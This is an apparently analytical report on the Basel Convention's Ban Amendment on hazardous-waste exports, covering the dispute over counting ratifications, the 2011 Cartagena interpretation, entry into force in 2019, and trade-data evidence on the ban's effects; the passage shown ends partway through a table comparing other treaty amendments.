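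The fast period came after the advice of March 2004, so the higher number doesn't seem to have discouraged governments at first. Ratifications may have slowed later because the governments most interested in ratifying had done so by 2006, or because the legal dispute gave the rest a reason to wait. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right.

The number of ratifications needed could not rise indefinitely, and would rise more slowly over time, because a limited number of states were left to join. If about 195 states and organisations had joined, three-fourths would have been 147. Membership has grown since, and a later EU document on EU Monitor puts three-quarters of the parties at 141. The size of the target was a bigger problem than its growth, because 128 was twice the number of ratifications the ban had collected in thirteen years.

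That problem also reflects badly on the ban's supporters. Basel Action Network told COP-9 that the "vast majority" of parties had always supported the ban. Yet only 63 of 170 (37%) had ratified it. If the vast majority had ratified, the amendment would have met the condition under either approach, and the dispute would not have mattered. Supporting the ban in meetings required little of governments, and many had done no more than that.

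### Governments' positions and their interests

The parties began formal discussion of the clause at COP-8 in Nairobi in late 2006, where they opened a consultation on how to interpret it. The EU, Norway and the United States sent written comments. The Convention's Open-ended Working Group, which prepares decisions between COPs, considered the matter in Geneva in September 2007 and asked for more comments. Bahrain, Canada, China, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Japan and Norway responded. Across both rounds, eight of the Convention's parties commented, one of them on behalf of the whole EU. Apparently only a few governments cared much about the dispute.

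In 2008 Japan, Canada, New Zealand and India pressed for a threshold of 128 ratifications, according to the Basel Action Network release. Many African and Arab countries opposed them and wanted the amendment to enter into force as early as possible. The network was not neutral, since it was campaigning against those four governments, but its account fits their records. Canada, Japan and New Zealand have never ratified the amendment. India had not ratified it by the end of 2003, and its officials had worried in 1995 about losing supplies of scrap metal.

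On the other side were Norway and the EU, which had both ratified in 1997. Basel Action Network reported that they argued at COP-9 that the parties were free to choose how to count. The EU openly supported the fixed-time approach at the next COP, in 2011, according to Down To Earth's *Nations discuss ban on toxic exports*. Since EU law already contained the ban, entry into force would have cost European exporters little. Kenya's environment minister, John Michuki, who had presided over COP-8, called on COP-9 to agree to the fixed-time approach "without further delay", Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. However, only four of the 43 ratifications at the end of 2003 came from African states.

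China's position is less clear. It ratified the amendment in 2001 and filed comments, but the US diplomats' cable names only the United States as belonging to either side, and Basel Action Network's release does not list China among the supporters of the higher number.

The United States was not a party, so it could not vote or add to the count, and its delegation focused on procedure instead. According to the cable on Scoop, the US and many other delegations argued that an agreed interpretation of Article 17 needed consensus because it would be a later agreement among all the parties about what the treaty means. Others replied that the COP's rules of procedure, which the parties had adopted by consensus, already allowed a majority vote.

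The procedural positions had the same practical effect as the legal ones. Until the parties decided otherwise, the depositary would continue to use the current-time approach. Under a consensus rule, one party could therefore keep the number at 128 without persuading anyone that this reading was correct. A majority vote would have favoured the other camp.

Every government whose position is clear took the legal view that suited its attitude to the ban. This suggests that better legal arguments would have changed few votes, because the governments were mostly arguing about whether they wanted the ban in force. Their motives don't make the legal arguments wrong. The UN lawyers had nothing to gain from the current-time approach and reached it before the formal consultation. The objection that this approach ignores three words of the treaty is also sound, even when a campaign group makes it.

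Entry into force would not by itself have bound Canada or Japan, but supporters told COP-9 that it would put pressure on all countries to ratify. Delay also blocked changes to the ban. In 1998 COP-4 had considered requests from countries that wanted to join Annex VII, and decided to leave the list unchanged until the amendment entered into force. Ten years later, the US diplomats reported, parties were still reluctant to modify an amendment that had no legal effect. Some delegates nevertheless argued that the ban needed revising to take account of the growing trade in old computers and a likely increase in waste shipments between developing countries.

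At COP-9 a contact group, a smaller negotiating session open to delegations, met throughout the week under Jürg Bally of Switzerland. It could not agree on what the clause meant or on whether to settle the question by consensus or by vote. Bally arranged informal evening talks on a compromise text but reported on the Friday morning that they had failed. The COP sent the working group a draft containing several alternative interpretations in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Indonesia, which was presiding, and Switzerland offered to lead informal talks on how to achieve the ban's aims while the legal question remained open.

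## 2008 to 2019: the agreed interpretation and the last ratifications

COP-9 ended without agreement on which of two ways of counting to use. In Nairobi in 2006, COP-8 had already adopted Decision VIII/30, which stressed that the parties have "the ultimate power to agree on the interpretation of the Convention", according to a later decision on the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment* page. The consultation that followed was meant to produce an agreed interpretation in time for COP-9.

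### Who could settle the meaning

The secretariat then asked the UN Office of Legal Affairs what majority the parties would need to adopt such a reading, especially one that departed from the depositary's current-time approach. The Office replied on 12 February 2007, and the secretariat has published extracts from the letter. The Office wrote that the depositary takes its own position "only in the absence of a clear indication of the will of the Parties". If the parties formally agreed on a reading, the depositary would follow it.

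The Office was more guarded about a vote, saying that a decision by a simple or two-thirds majority would "be taken into account, together with the context" in interpreting the clause. The phrase comes from Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to consider later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning, along with its wording and purpose. A majority decision would have been one piece of evidence, and the Office did not promise in its letter that the depositary would change its count because of it.

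This strengthened the governments that preferred the current-time approach, since they could keep it in place by withholding their agreement. Supporters of the ban needed consensus, or something close to it, so they had to offer those governments a deal they could accept.

### The Indonesian-Swiss initiative

When the contact group at COP-9 failed to agree, the meeting's president, Rachmat Witoelar of Indonesia, issued a statement to get around the deadlock. In the text, available on the United Nations environmental treaty portal InforMEA, Witoelar noted that the parties had no consensus on the number of ratifications needed. He called on all of them to ratify sooner and to start "country-led initiatives" that would serve the ban's aims while the legal question stayed open. His examples were clearer criteria for hazardous waste, more precise customs codes, better tracking of shipments, and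 national laws with the same aims as the ban. In decision IX/26, the COP acknowledged the statement and invited parties to take it into account "wherever possible", but did not require them to.

Indonesia and Switzerland took up the invitation and held informal talks with other governments, between the formal meetings, on how to protect countries that could not manage imported waste safely. By July 2011 the talks had produced draft recommendations for COP-10. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2011)411* (2011), a European Commission paper, summarises the part on Article 17. The draft adopted the fixed-time approach, "without prejudice to any other multilateral environmental agreement", and stated that this reading did not compel any party to ratify an amendment. The Commission proposed that the EU support the draft.

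The two governments put this text into a seven-part package. By then many delegates on both sides accepted that the ban would not solve several current problems, including illegal shipments, poor treatment plants and the growing waste trade between developing countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 October 2011* (2011) concludes that this shared view let Indonesia and Switzerland build consensus on the practical measures first and then attach the ban to them.

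### The objections at COP-10

COP-10 met in Cartagena, Colombia, from 17 to 21 October 2011. On the first day the EU, Colombia, Egypt and Iraq supported the fixed-time approach. Down To Earth reported that the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaigning law group, argued that this approach better fitted the rules of treaty interpretation.

Japan objected that the Ban Amendment did not belong with the other six parts, because the waste trade had changed and recycling technology had improved since 1995. Japan and India asked for more discussion of Article 17 in a contact group. Canada, Australia and China broadly supported the initiative but also wanted a contact group to examine it.

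Osvaldo Alvarez of Chile chaired that group, which settled the other parts before turning to the ban. When it reached Article 17, most participants accepted the fixed-time approach. One asked how it could be reconciled with the UN lawyers' recommendation to use the other way of counting. The answer was that the COP had the legal authority to choose, and the group eventually agreed.

The COP adopted the decision unchanged on the final Friday. In their closing statements, Japan, Australia and New Zealand said they would have preferred the current-time approach. Japan added that the ban might be ineffective and could increase illegal traffic. None of the three blocked the consensus, although any of them could have.

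According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Japan, Australia and Canada gave way to avoid jeopardising the whole package. Many delegates also thought that the parties would settle the matter at this meeting or never, and the UN's Rio+20 conference on sustainable development was less than a year away. The objectors also gave up little, since each could still refuse to ratify.

Mines and Communities (2011), a campaign website, reported that Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and India had "changed their stance". The five countries changed their position on how to count the ratifications needed for the amendment to enter into force, but none has ratified it.

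### What the parties agreed

Decision BC-10/3 adopts the fixed-time approach, under which an amendment enters into force once three-fourths of the states and organisations that were "parties at the time of the adoption" have accepted it. Only those parties are included in the total, and only their ratifications count towards the three-fourths. This rules out the reading behind the old figure of 62, which started from the parties represented at COP-3. The total includes parties that missed that meeting and those that, like Russia, attended and objected. The interpretation also applies to future amendments to the Convention.

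The decision gives no number, so somebody still had to count the parties as of 22 September 1995. The secretariat uses 87, which makes the target 66. The accession dates in Basel Action Network's *Country Status*, a table updated in April 2026, support that figure. A country becomes a party to the Convention ninety days after it deposits its instrument, and by that rule 87 states, plus the European Community, were parties on the day of adoption. This count excludes Iraq, for which the table gives a 1994 date but which attended COP-9 as a non-party. One passage on the same page gives a total of 90 parties in 1995, which would have raised the target to 68.

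Iceland deposited its instrument on 28 June 1995, but under the ninety-day rule it became a party only on 26 September, four days after the parties adopted the amendment. Its ratification of the amendment in 2018 therefore did not count towards the 66.

The first of the two reservations was that the decision does not affect other environmental treaties. This addressed a concern of Japan and Australia, and both repeated the point in their closing statements. Many treaties have unclear amendment clauses, and a government that preferred the current-time approach for those treaties did not want Cartagena used as a precedent. The depositary could keep applying its usual rule to the other treaties.

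The other reservation is that the interpretation "does not compel any party to ratify the Ban Amendment". This adds nothing legally, because an amendment to the Convention binds only the parties that consent to it, but it allowed a government to accept the count without politically endorsing the ban. The preamble makes a similar concession by calling the ban "one way" of protecting countries that cannot manage waste safely and listing others, including strict use of the consent procedure and national legislation.

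### What else the package offered

The remaining six parts gave something to governments that wanted to keep trading in waste and to those that wanted protection from it:

- **Sound management.** A technical expert group would draw up a framework for managing hazardous waste in an environmentally sound way. Japan and Canada wanted to take part, and Japan set aside $200,000 for the work.
- **Legal clarity.** The secretariat would study how to interpret key terms in the Convention. Part of the concern was used goods near the end of their life, which may reach poor countries as charitable donations without being classed as waste.
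- **Regional centres.** The Convention's training centres would help parties to ratify the ban or to prohibit imports under national law. An earlier draft asked the centres to "encourage" ratification, and the contact group weakened this to "assist".
- **Illegal traffic.** The secretariat would work with the World Customs Organization on customs codes, and collect good examples of how countries send illegal shipments back.
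- **Import bans.** Developing countries that had trouble prohibiting imports would get help.
- **Capacity building.** The centres would measure what parties needed, and the World Health Organization was invited to study how poor waste management affects health.

South Africa, speaking for the African Group, valued the package partly because it might address donated and near-end-of-life goods, which the ban does not cover. The Basel Convention (2011) press release said the decision served both the countries that wanted to adhere to the ban and those that wanted to trade.

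The section on the ban also invited practical help with ratification. It mentioned regional meetings, studies of what ratification would mean for particular countries, and the Nordic Initiative, through which the Nordic countries helped governments that had legal or technical difficulties in ratifying.

### Interpretation or amendment in disguise

Because the parties called their decision an interpretation, it took effect at once. A change to the wording of Article 17 would have needed ratification by three-fourths of the parties, and nobody could have said how many ratifications that meant, because paragraph 5 was the clause in dispute.

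The decision was arguably an amendment, though it was called an interpretation. Article 17 does not contain the phrase "parties at the time of the adoption". In the rest of paragraph 5, "acceptance" means depositing a formal instrument, which is different from having been a party in 1995. The UN lawyers had also written in 2004 that the depositary could use the fixed-time approach only where a treaty specified it, and this treaty did not.

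The case for calling it an interpretation is better. An interpretation selects a meaning that the words can reasonably bear, and one was necessary here because the literal reading lets a single ratification suffice. The current-time approach also adds words to the clause, because Article 17 does not mention the parties at the time of each deposit. The lawyers called the clause ambiguous and described their method as one for cases where the parties had not made their will clear. The COP also did not change the required fraction. The objection would be much stronger if the COP had agreed that half the parties were enough, because that would have contradicted the text.

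It is harder to say whether the decision was an agreement "between the parties", as Article 31(3)(a) requires. The Convention had 178 parties at the time, but only 118 had submitted credentials for COP-10, so up to 60 may have had no part in the consensus.

International courts have sometimes accepted less than literal unanimity. A document by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, discusses a case against Turkey in which the European Court of Human Rights relied on a practice showing "practically universal agreement" among the states, with two possible exceptions. The Commission inferred that interpreters have some margin in deciding whether an agreement exists. But that case concerned how states had applied a treaty over time, and two possible exceptions are far fewer than sixty absentees.

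Events after 2011 support the decision more strongly. The absent parties had almost eight years to object before the count had any legal effect. At COP-14 in spring 2019, the parties used the same reading when they called for the last ratifications, and the depositary then applied it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendement à la Convention de Bâle sur le contrôle des mouvements transfrontières*, the depositary's French-language record of the amendment, reproduces no objection to the count. The only declaration by a ratifying state that it reproduces is Syria's, about its relations with Israel. It gives 5 December 2019 as the date of entry into force "in accordance with" paragraph 5 but quotes the paragraph with its old wording, so someone who reads only the treaty still cannot tell which parties to count.

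The agreement also left one dispute from 2008 unresolved. Because the parties at Cartagena agreed by consensus, they never had to decide whether a majority vote could have settled the meaning of Article 17.

### The last seventeen ratifications

The amendment needed 66 ratifications from original parties. By COP-10 it had 71 ratifications, but only 49 were from original parties, so 17 were still missing. The other 22 came from later parties and the European Community, whose ratification does not count, presumably because its member states are counted individually.

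Morrison and Carsten (2011) reported in the press that the remaining ratifications would probably arrive within two to five years, but they took almost eight. The table combines the ratification dates in the depositary's record with the accession dates collected by Basel Action Network.

| Period | Original parties that ratified | Later parties that ratified | Original parties so far | All ratifications so far |
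|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to COP-10 | | | 49 | 71 |
| Rest of 2011, and 2012 | none | Malta, Lesotho | 49 | 73 |
| 2013 | Saudi Arabia, Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala | none | 53 | 77 |
| 2014 | none | Benin, Colombia, Congo | 53 | 80 |
| 2015 | Peru, Seychelles, El Salvador | Jamaica, Niger | 56 | 85 |
| 2016 | Iran, South Africa, Antigua and Barbuda | none | 59 | 88 |
| 2017 | Guinea, Maldives, Malawi, Lebanon | Algeria | 63 | 93 |
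| 2018 | Namibia | Iceland | 64 | 95 |
| 2019, to 6 September | Saint Kitts and Nevis, Croatia | none | 66 | 97 |

Nine of the 26 ratifications in this period did not count toward the amendment's entry into force. The first that counted, from Saudi Arabia, came almost fifteen months after COP-10. In 2014, three governments completed their domestic procedures, but none of their ratifications counted.

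The countries that had still not ratified in 2011 also had weak reasons to act. Of the 17 that eventually completed the count, only Croatia, an EU member since 2013, was on the list of countries the ban restrains. For the other 16, ratification created no new duty to stop exports. Some may have needed help with the legal work. The secretariat says it assisted individual governments, but the published record does not show which of these efforts led to a ratification.

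Ratification sped up only a little after the parties settled the legal question. Between COP-9 and COP-10, six original parties ratified in a little over three years, or about 1.8 a year. Between COP-10 and September 2019, the rate was about 2.2 a year. The numbers are small, and the governments that had not ratified by 2011 were probably the slower ones, so the settlement could have had a larger effect than these rates show. Still, the rates give little support to the idea that many governments had been waiting for the parties to agree on how to count ratifications.

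In a decision posted on InforMEA, the parties at COP-14 noted that "only two additional instruments" from original parties were needed. Saint Kitts and Nevis deposited one on 29 August 2019, and Croatia deposited the other on 6 September. After the ninety-day period, the amendment entered into force on 5 December.

If the European Community had counted as an original party, the total would have been 88 and the target still 66, and Saint Kitts and Nevis's ratification would have met that target eight days earlier.

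Croatia's ratification brought the total to 66 of the 87 original parties, the minimum needed to reach three-fourths. Without it, the amendment could not have entered into force until one of the other 21 ratified. The next to do so was Costa Rica, on 21 November 2019. Mexico followed in 2022 and Brazil in 2023. The 18 original parties that have not ratified include Canada, Japan, India and Russia.

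### What the current-time approach would have required

To enter into force, the amendment needed ratification by 66 of the 87 parties the Convention had in 1995, according to the secretariat's announcement, *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to prevent* (Basel Convention, 2019). By 2019 the Convention had 187 parties, of which 97 (52%) had ratified the amendment. Press reports that three-fourths of all parties had ratified it are mistaken.

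Under the current-time approach, the amendment would have needed ratifications from three-fourths of the 187 parties, or 141, and was 44 short. The depositary's record now lists 104 ratifications, and Basel Action Network's table of April 2026 lists 191 parties, so the amendment would need 144 and would still be 40 short.

| Date | All parties | Needed under the current-time approach | Received | Missing | Missing under the fixed-time approach |
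|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | 178 | 134 | 71 | 63 | 17 |
| 6 September 2019 | 187 | 141 | 97 | 44 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 191 | 144 | 104 | 40 | 0 |

Seven more parties have ratified since September 2019, about one a year. At that pace, the missing 40 ratifications would take about four decades, even if no other state joined the Convention. Four states have joined since September 2019 (Tuvalu, Grenada, Solomon Islands and San Marino). None has ratified the amendment, and together they would have raised the target by three.

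The comparison probably makes the current-time approach look somewhat worse than it would have been. Once the amendment was in force, governments had less reason to hurry, and campaigners had less reason to press them. If the target had been 141, the secretariat and the Nordic countries might also have worked harder on later parties, whose ratifications would have counted. But the amendment would have needed 44 more ratifications by September 2019, besides the 26 that came after COP-10. Extra effort alone probably would not have produced that many.

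If the drafters had written the fixed-time approach into Article 17 in 1989, and every government had ratified on the day it actually did, Croatia's ratification would still have been the 66th and the amendment would still have entered into force on 5 December 2019. Doubt about how to count ratifications therefore delayed the ban only if it discouraged governments from ratifying. The pace of ratification changed little after 2011, which suggests that this effect was modest. The current-time approach would have kept the ban out of force to this day, but the parties chose the fixed-time approach, which required ratification by 66 of the original parties.

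## What the ban did before and after it became law

The European Union banned exports of hazardous waste for recycling to countries outside the OECD from 1 January 1998, the day after the phase-out date in the Ban Amendment. The amendment itself did not bind any country for almost another twenty-two years, but any government could pass the ban as national law without waiting for it to take effect.

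### The EU's export ban of 1997

The EU amended its existing law on waste shipments within, into and out of the Community, *Council Regulation (EEC) No 259/93* (1993). A bill to stop exports for recovery was before the European Parliament when COP-3 met. Ivar Virgin, the Swedish member in charge of the bill, was "just in time" to table amendments that brought it into line with the parties' decision, according to the European Parliament's *Waste* file. The Council passed the bill as Regulation 120/97 on 20 January 1997, according to EU Monitor. The Community ratified the Ban Amendment on 30 September, eight months later.

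From 1998 the regulation barred firms from exporting the hazardous wastes listed in its Annex V for recovery, except to countries covered by the OECD's decision on waste shipments, according to recitals on Lexploria, a legal database. In exceptional cases a member state could exempt a particular waste if the holder had documents showing that the waste lacked the relevant hazardous properties.

The EU ban was part of a regulation, so it applied directly in all member states and later in every country that joined. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway followed the same rules under their economic agreement with the EU, according to Basel Action Network. Regulation 1013/2006 replaced the 1993 law and kept the ban. Revolve, a media outlet, reports that the rules in use since 21 May 2026 also keep it.

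### Import bans in other countries

Importing countries could restrict imports themselves, and several groups of them agreed on regional treaties to do so, some before COP-3. The membership figures come from Basel Action Network's April 2026 table.

| Treaty | Agreed | Members | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamako Convention | January 1991 | 28 | imports of hazardous waste into Africa |
| Central American agreement | December 1992 | 6 | imports of hazardous waste into the region |
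| Waigani Convention | September 1995 | 10 | imports by Pacific island members, and exports to Pacific island countries from Australia and New Zealand |
| Izmir Protocol | October 1996 | 7 | exports to non-OECD countries, and imports by Mediterranean members outside the European Community |

Governments also restricted waste imports on their own. In *Leveraging Foreign Garbage*, Calacino and Wellhausen (2021) counted 541 such restrictions by 115 countries between 1970 and 2019. The count covers all kinds of waste, and some of the measures were mild, such as China's 2003 rule that electronic waste could enter only through certain ports. Others went further than the Ban Amendment. A 2019 South African rule, "No person shall import waste from a developed country", applies Article 4A's ban to importers and extends it to non-hazardous waste.

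These bans had a legal advantage over the amendment because the original Convention requires every party to respect them. An import ban that Ghana or Thailand has notified therefore restrains Canadian and Japanese exporters, even though neither Canada nor Japan has accepted the Ban Amendment.

Their weakness was enforcement. China stopped a wide range of waste imports in January 2018. *Clearly Hazardous, Obscurely Regulated* (Khan, 2020) describes how, in the following months, port inspectors elsewhere in Asia found large quantities of hazardous waste labelled as recyclable plastic. It came from Australia, Canada, the United States and the EU, where exporting it had been illegal for twenty years. Canada's border agency, cited by Khan, said that a third of the export shipments it had marked as high-risk went unexamined. Supporters had argued in 1995 that exporting countries' authorities should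 carry the burden because they were better able to. They may be, but a law alone does not ensure that they inspect shipments.

### Why Annex VII stayed closed

The delay had a clearer effect on the list of countries whose exports the ban restricts. A country that joins the list accepts limits on its exports but can keep receiving hazardous waste from the other members. Two governments asked to join before COP-4, which met in Kuching, Malaysia, from 23 to 27 February 1998. Basel Action Network's *UNEP/CHW.4/8* (1997) reproduces Monaco's proposal to add its name after Liechtenstein's, and its *UNEP/CHW.4/9* (1997) contains Israel's proposal, which added both countries. Slovenia made a similar request at the last minute.

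The fullest account of what followed is Basel Action Network's *Basel Ban Victory at COP4*, written by campaigners who wanted no additions. According to them, the parties considered four options:

- Arab states, most African states, China, Cuba and Sri Lanka wanted to admit nobody.
- Canada wanted to admit any country that asked.
- The EU wanted to admit only Monaco, which had a customs union with France.
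- The United States, Australia, New Zealand, Brazil, Argentina, Chile, South Africa and the Philippines wanted criteria for deciding who could join.

Admitting Monaco seemed harmless, since it had no plans to import hazardous waste. Many Arab and African delegates still refused, because admitting Monaco but not Israel would have looked like prejudice against Israel.

China suggested that the parties should at least wait until the amendment was in force before changing the list, and this became the majority view. Supporters argued that governments that had ratified or were preparing to might have to start again if the list changed, and that those still deciding would not know what they were agreeing to. Canada's ambassador for the environment, John Fraser, replied that one COP should not bind the next and that the parties would have to wait for an unknown number of years.

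After Saudi Arabia hinted at a vote, the remaining opponents let the text pass. The parties decided to leave Annex VII unchanged "until the amendment contained in III/1 enters into force", according to Basel Action Network's *Final Decision on Annex VII* (1998). They also ordered a study of the issues. Fraser was right about the wait, which lasted twenty-one years and nine months.

The list still grew whenever the OECD or the EU admitted a new member. Slovenia entered through the EU in 2004 and Israel through the OECD in 2010. Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica also entered through the OECD. Monaco belongs to neither and remains off the list. For two decades, a country could join only through the OECD or the EU, which admit members for reasons that have little to do with waste.

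An earlier entry into force would have removed the formal bar to adding countries to Annex VII, but the parties might still not have added any. The largest group at COP-4 opposed any additions on principle. Basel Action Network argued that criteria based on good recycling plants missed the purpose of the annex, which was to identify countries able to deal with their own waste. Most governments that agreed with this in 1998 would probably still have agreed in 2005.

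### The division of 1995 and the trade that followed

The parties had divided countries into rich exporters of hazardous waste and poor recipients. Yang (2020), in *Trade for the Environment*, argues that this division is out of date. Factories moved to developing countries and their residents bought more electronics, paint and other goods that become hazardous when discarded, so these countries now produce a lot of hazardous waste themselves. Some also have the industry to recycle it. Beveridge & Diamond's *Basel Ban Amendment to Restrict International Trade in Hazardous Recyclables* (2019), a law firm's briefing, names Singapore, China and Malaysia as countries outside Annex VII that have advanced recycling plants. A Belgian firm may therefore send hazardous scrap to Mexico, which is in Annex VII, if Mexico consents, but not to Singapore.

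Yang used parties' reports to the Basel secretariat, which follow the Convention's definition of hazardous waste. About 87% of the reported trade was between industrialised countries. Their imports rose from 2.95 million tons in 1998 to 11.8 million in 2011, and about 70% of the waste went to recycling.

The 87% figure shows that rich countries trade a great deal of hazardous waste with one another, but it cannot show that dumping in poor countries had become unimportant. EU states report fully, while China and India often report only the waste they generate and the United States reports nothing. EU law had also banned exports to poorer countries throughout those years, so legal shipments of that kind should be rare in the data, and illegal shipments go unreported.

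Trade statistics give a different picture, although they include a lot of ordinary scrap. Kellenberg and Levinson (2013), in *Waste of Effort?*, added up 60 customs categories of waste and scrap for 1988 to 2008:

| Direction of trade | Million tons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between Annex VII countries | 1,295 | 60% |
| From Annex VII countries to others | 456 | 21% |
| From other countries to Annex VII countries | 202 | 9% |
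| Between other countries | 211 | 10% |

Article 4A covers only the hazardous part of the second row and none of the last row, which was already almost half as large. A shipment of old computers from China to Pakistan therefore needs consent but is not banned. The official reports do not show how much of this trade is electronic waste, because the Basel database has no category for it. A separate set of amendments has required prior consent for all electronic waste since 2025, as UN Today reports.

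### Whom the ban binds now

Annex VII has covered 44 states since the OECD's membership last changed in 2021. Basel Action Network's table shows that 37 of them have ratified the amendment, including all 27 EU members. The other seven are Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, which are parties to the Convention, and the United States, which is not.

The legal position depends on the exporter. Suppose a firm wants to send used batteries that count as hazardous waste to Malaysia for recycling. Malaysia is outside Annex VII and ratified the amendment in 2001.

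**Germany** ratified in 2002, so it must stop the shipment even if Malaysia wants the batteries. Beveridge & Diamond point out that Article 4A forbids exports to every state outside the list, including states that have not ratified the amendment or joined the Convention. EU law had already banned such shipments since 1998. Since December 2019, Germany has also owed the ban to other countries, so the EU could not repeal it without putting its members in breach of the treaty. The United Kingdom left the EU on 31 January 2020, but it had ratified the amendment in 1997, so the treaty still forbids these exports even if the UK drops the EU's rules.

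Canada is a party to the Basel Convention but has not ratified the amendment. The Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related to the Ban Amendment* confirms that such a state has no duty to prohibit the export. Canada must notify Malaysia and may allow the export if Malaysia agrees in writing. Malaysia's own ratification does not change this, so to keep the batteries out it has to refuse consent or prohibit the import under its own law. Japan is in the same position. So is Australia, except that the Waigani Convention bars it from sending hazardous waste to Pacific island countries.

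In the doctoral thesis *The Basel Convention as an Evolving Treaty Regime*, Setiawan (2022) notes that the amendment's preamble treats exports to developing countries as carrying a high risk of unsound management. Setiawan thinks this may tighten the general duty of sound management in any shipment involving at least one state that has ratified the amendment, as Malaysia has. If so, Canada could owe Malaysia more than the consent procedure requires. But Setiawan accepts that this reading currently has limited reach. It is hard to reconcile with the rule that an amendment binds only those who accept it, and with the assurance in the 2011 decision that no party had to ratify.

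The United States signed the Basel Convention but never ratified it, so neither the Convention nor the ban binds it. Shipping hazardous waste from the United States to Malaysia is still usually illegal, but Malaysia would be the one in breach, because parties may not trade hazardous waste with non-parties unless they have a separate agreement under Article 11 with equally sound standards. The United States has such an agreement with Malaysia, but Yang describes it as covering waste sent from American companies' factories in Malaysia to the United States. Malaysian customs officers therefore have to catch a shipment from the United States, whereas German officers would have stopped the same shipment before it left Germany.

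The Convention's rule against trade with non-parties puts pressure on outsiders to join. In preliminary conference slides titled *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements*, Deltas and Thakur (2023) estimate that joining cuts the value of a country's waste trade by 42% when members already account for half of the trade. Joining makes almost no difference when members' share is 70%, and raises the value by 159% when it is 90%, because staying out then closes most markets. The Ban Amendment instead gives listed countries a reason to stay out, since a country that refuses it keeps its access to buyers in developing countries and faces fewer competitors there.

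On 5 December 2019, 34 listed states had ratified the amendment, and 31 of them were already bound by the EU's rules. The amendment's entry into force that day could have created a new export ban only for Switzerland, Turkey and Chile, and some of them may already have had one in national law.

### What the trade data show

Kellenberg and Levinson tried to measure whether ratifying the ban reduced the trade it was meant to stop. After listed exporters ratified, their average yearly shipments to unlisted countries doubled, to 34,000 tons per pair of countries. Because world waste trade grew almost fivefold between 1992 and 2008, from 45 to 221 million tons, this doubling does not mean that the ban increased trade.

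They used a gravity model, the standard tool for trade between pairs of countries. It predicts more trade between large economies and less between distant ones, and then tests whether a policy explains what is left. In simplified form:

ln X = b × D + other factors

X is the tonnage that one country ships to another in a year. D is 1 if an Annex VII exporter has ratified the ban and the importer is outside Annex VII, and 0 otherwise. The implied change in trade is e^b − 1, so b = −0.401 means a fall of 33%. The data cover 46,149 yearly flows among 124 countries from 1988 to 2008.

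The result depends on what the other factors include:

| Factors taken into account | b | Implied change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy size, distance, trade agreements, general growth | −0.401 | −33% | yes |
| Anything particular to one exporter or one importer in a given year | −0.409 | −33% | yes |
| The same, plus anything permanent about each pair of countries | −0.167 | about −15% | no |

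The last row compares each pair of countries with its own past. Most of the apparent effect disappears in that comparison, which suggests that the countries that ratified were shipping less to poorer countries anyway. In the raw averages, shipments grew after exporters ratified, by 17,051 tons to other listed countries and by 17,290 tons to unlisted ones. If the ban had worked, shipments to unlisted countries should have grown much less.

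Kellenberg and Levinson also checked whether exporters evaded the ban by routing waste through listed countries that had not ratified. Germany, for example, may legally ship to Canada, which may ship to Malaysia with consent. The study found no sign of such rerouting. If anything, the countries that took a larger share of their imports from ratifying states sent a smaller share of their exports to unlisted countries.

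They did find one effect, using a narrower list of 20 categories that are almost entirely hazardous. When an unlisted importing country ratified, shipments to it from listed countries fell by about 45%. The amendment gives importers no duties, so ratification itself probably didn't cause the drop. A government that ratifies has probably also decided to restrict imports, which it could do without the amendment.

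### Measuring a ban that some states applied early

Kellenberg and Levinson knew that the amendment was not in force, and noted that most countries that ratified had put the ban into domestic law. Their test treats each country's ban as starting when the country ratified. This is wrong for the EU, where the export ban took effect in fifteen countries on 1 January 1998, before nine of them had ratified. In the data, the Netherlands gets a ban in 2001, Germany in 2002 and France in 2003, although nothing changed for their exporters in those years. Greece, Ireland and Italy ratified after 2008, so they count as countries without a ban for the whole period.

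This pushes the estimate towards zero. If the EU regulation had stopped every banned shipment in 1998, German exports would have fallen four years before Germany ratified, and comparing each pair with its own past would show no drop in 2002. The study is therefore good evidence that the act of ratifying changed little, but much weaker evidence about the export ban itself.

The customs categories also mix hazardous and harmless waste, and their yearly totals correlate at only about 0.5 with the hazardous-waste figures that parties report under the Convention. The model uses logarithms, which cannot handle zeros, so it leaves out every pair of countries in the years when they traded no waste. If the ban ended a trade completely, that trade would disappear from the data instead of counting as a fall. Deltas and Thakur use a method that keeps the zeros, with 428,151 observations, but they apply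 it to membership of the Convention, not to the ban.

A better test would date the ban from 1998, when it became binding law for EU exporters. It would compare hazardous waste shipments from the EU to poorer countries before and after that year with those from Canada, Japan and the United States, which had no such law. *Waste haven effect* comes closer to this test. It uses a gravity model to estimate how the EU's waste-shipment regulation affected trade in hazardous waste, and finds too little evidence to conclude that the EU's less developed members had become havens for waste.

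Yang reports that hazardous-waste shipments between EU countries rose from 7.28 million tons in 2001 to 25.8 million in 2016, and thinks the export ban helped by encouraging countries to specialise. Germany, which was caught dumping waste in developing countries in the 1980s, became Europe's largest importer. The single market and common rules would also have encouraged this growth in trade, and Yang's figures do not separate the causes.

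The EU generated 28% more hazardous waste in 2009 than in 2000, although the ban was in place and campaigners had claimed that firms unable to export their waste cheaply would produce less of it. The amount might have risen faster without the ban, but firms could still send their waste to a neighbouring country, and EU exports of hazardous waste rose by 131% over the same years.

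## How long other treaty amendments took, and why

Several other treaty amendments have waited a decade or more for enough ratifications, and one waited longer than the Ban Amendment. The table compares six amendments, which concern trade in endangered species (CITES), the protection of nuclear material, the public's environmental rights (the Aarhus Convention), dumping at sea (the London Protocol) and greenhouse gases (the Doha and Kigali Amendments).

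| Amendment | Adopted | In force | Share required | Parties counted | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITES, Gaborone Amendment | 30 April 1983 | 29 November 2013 | two-thirds (54 of 80) | original parties | 30.6 |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 8 July 2005 | 8 May 2016 | two-thirds (102 of 152) | all current parties | 10.8 |
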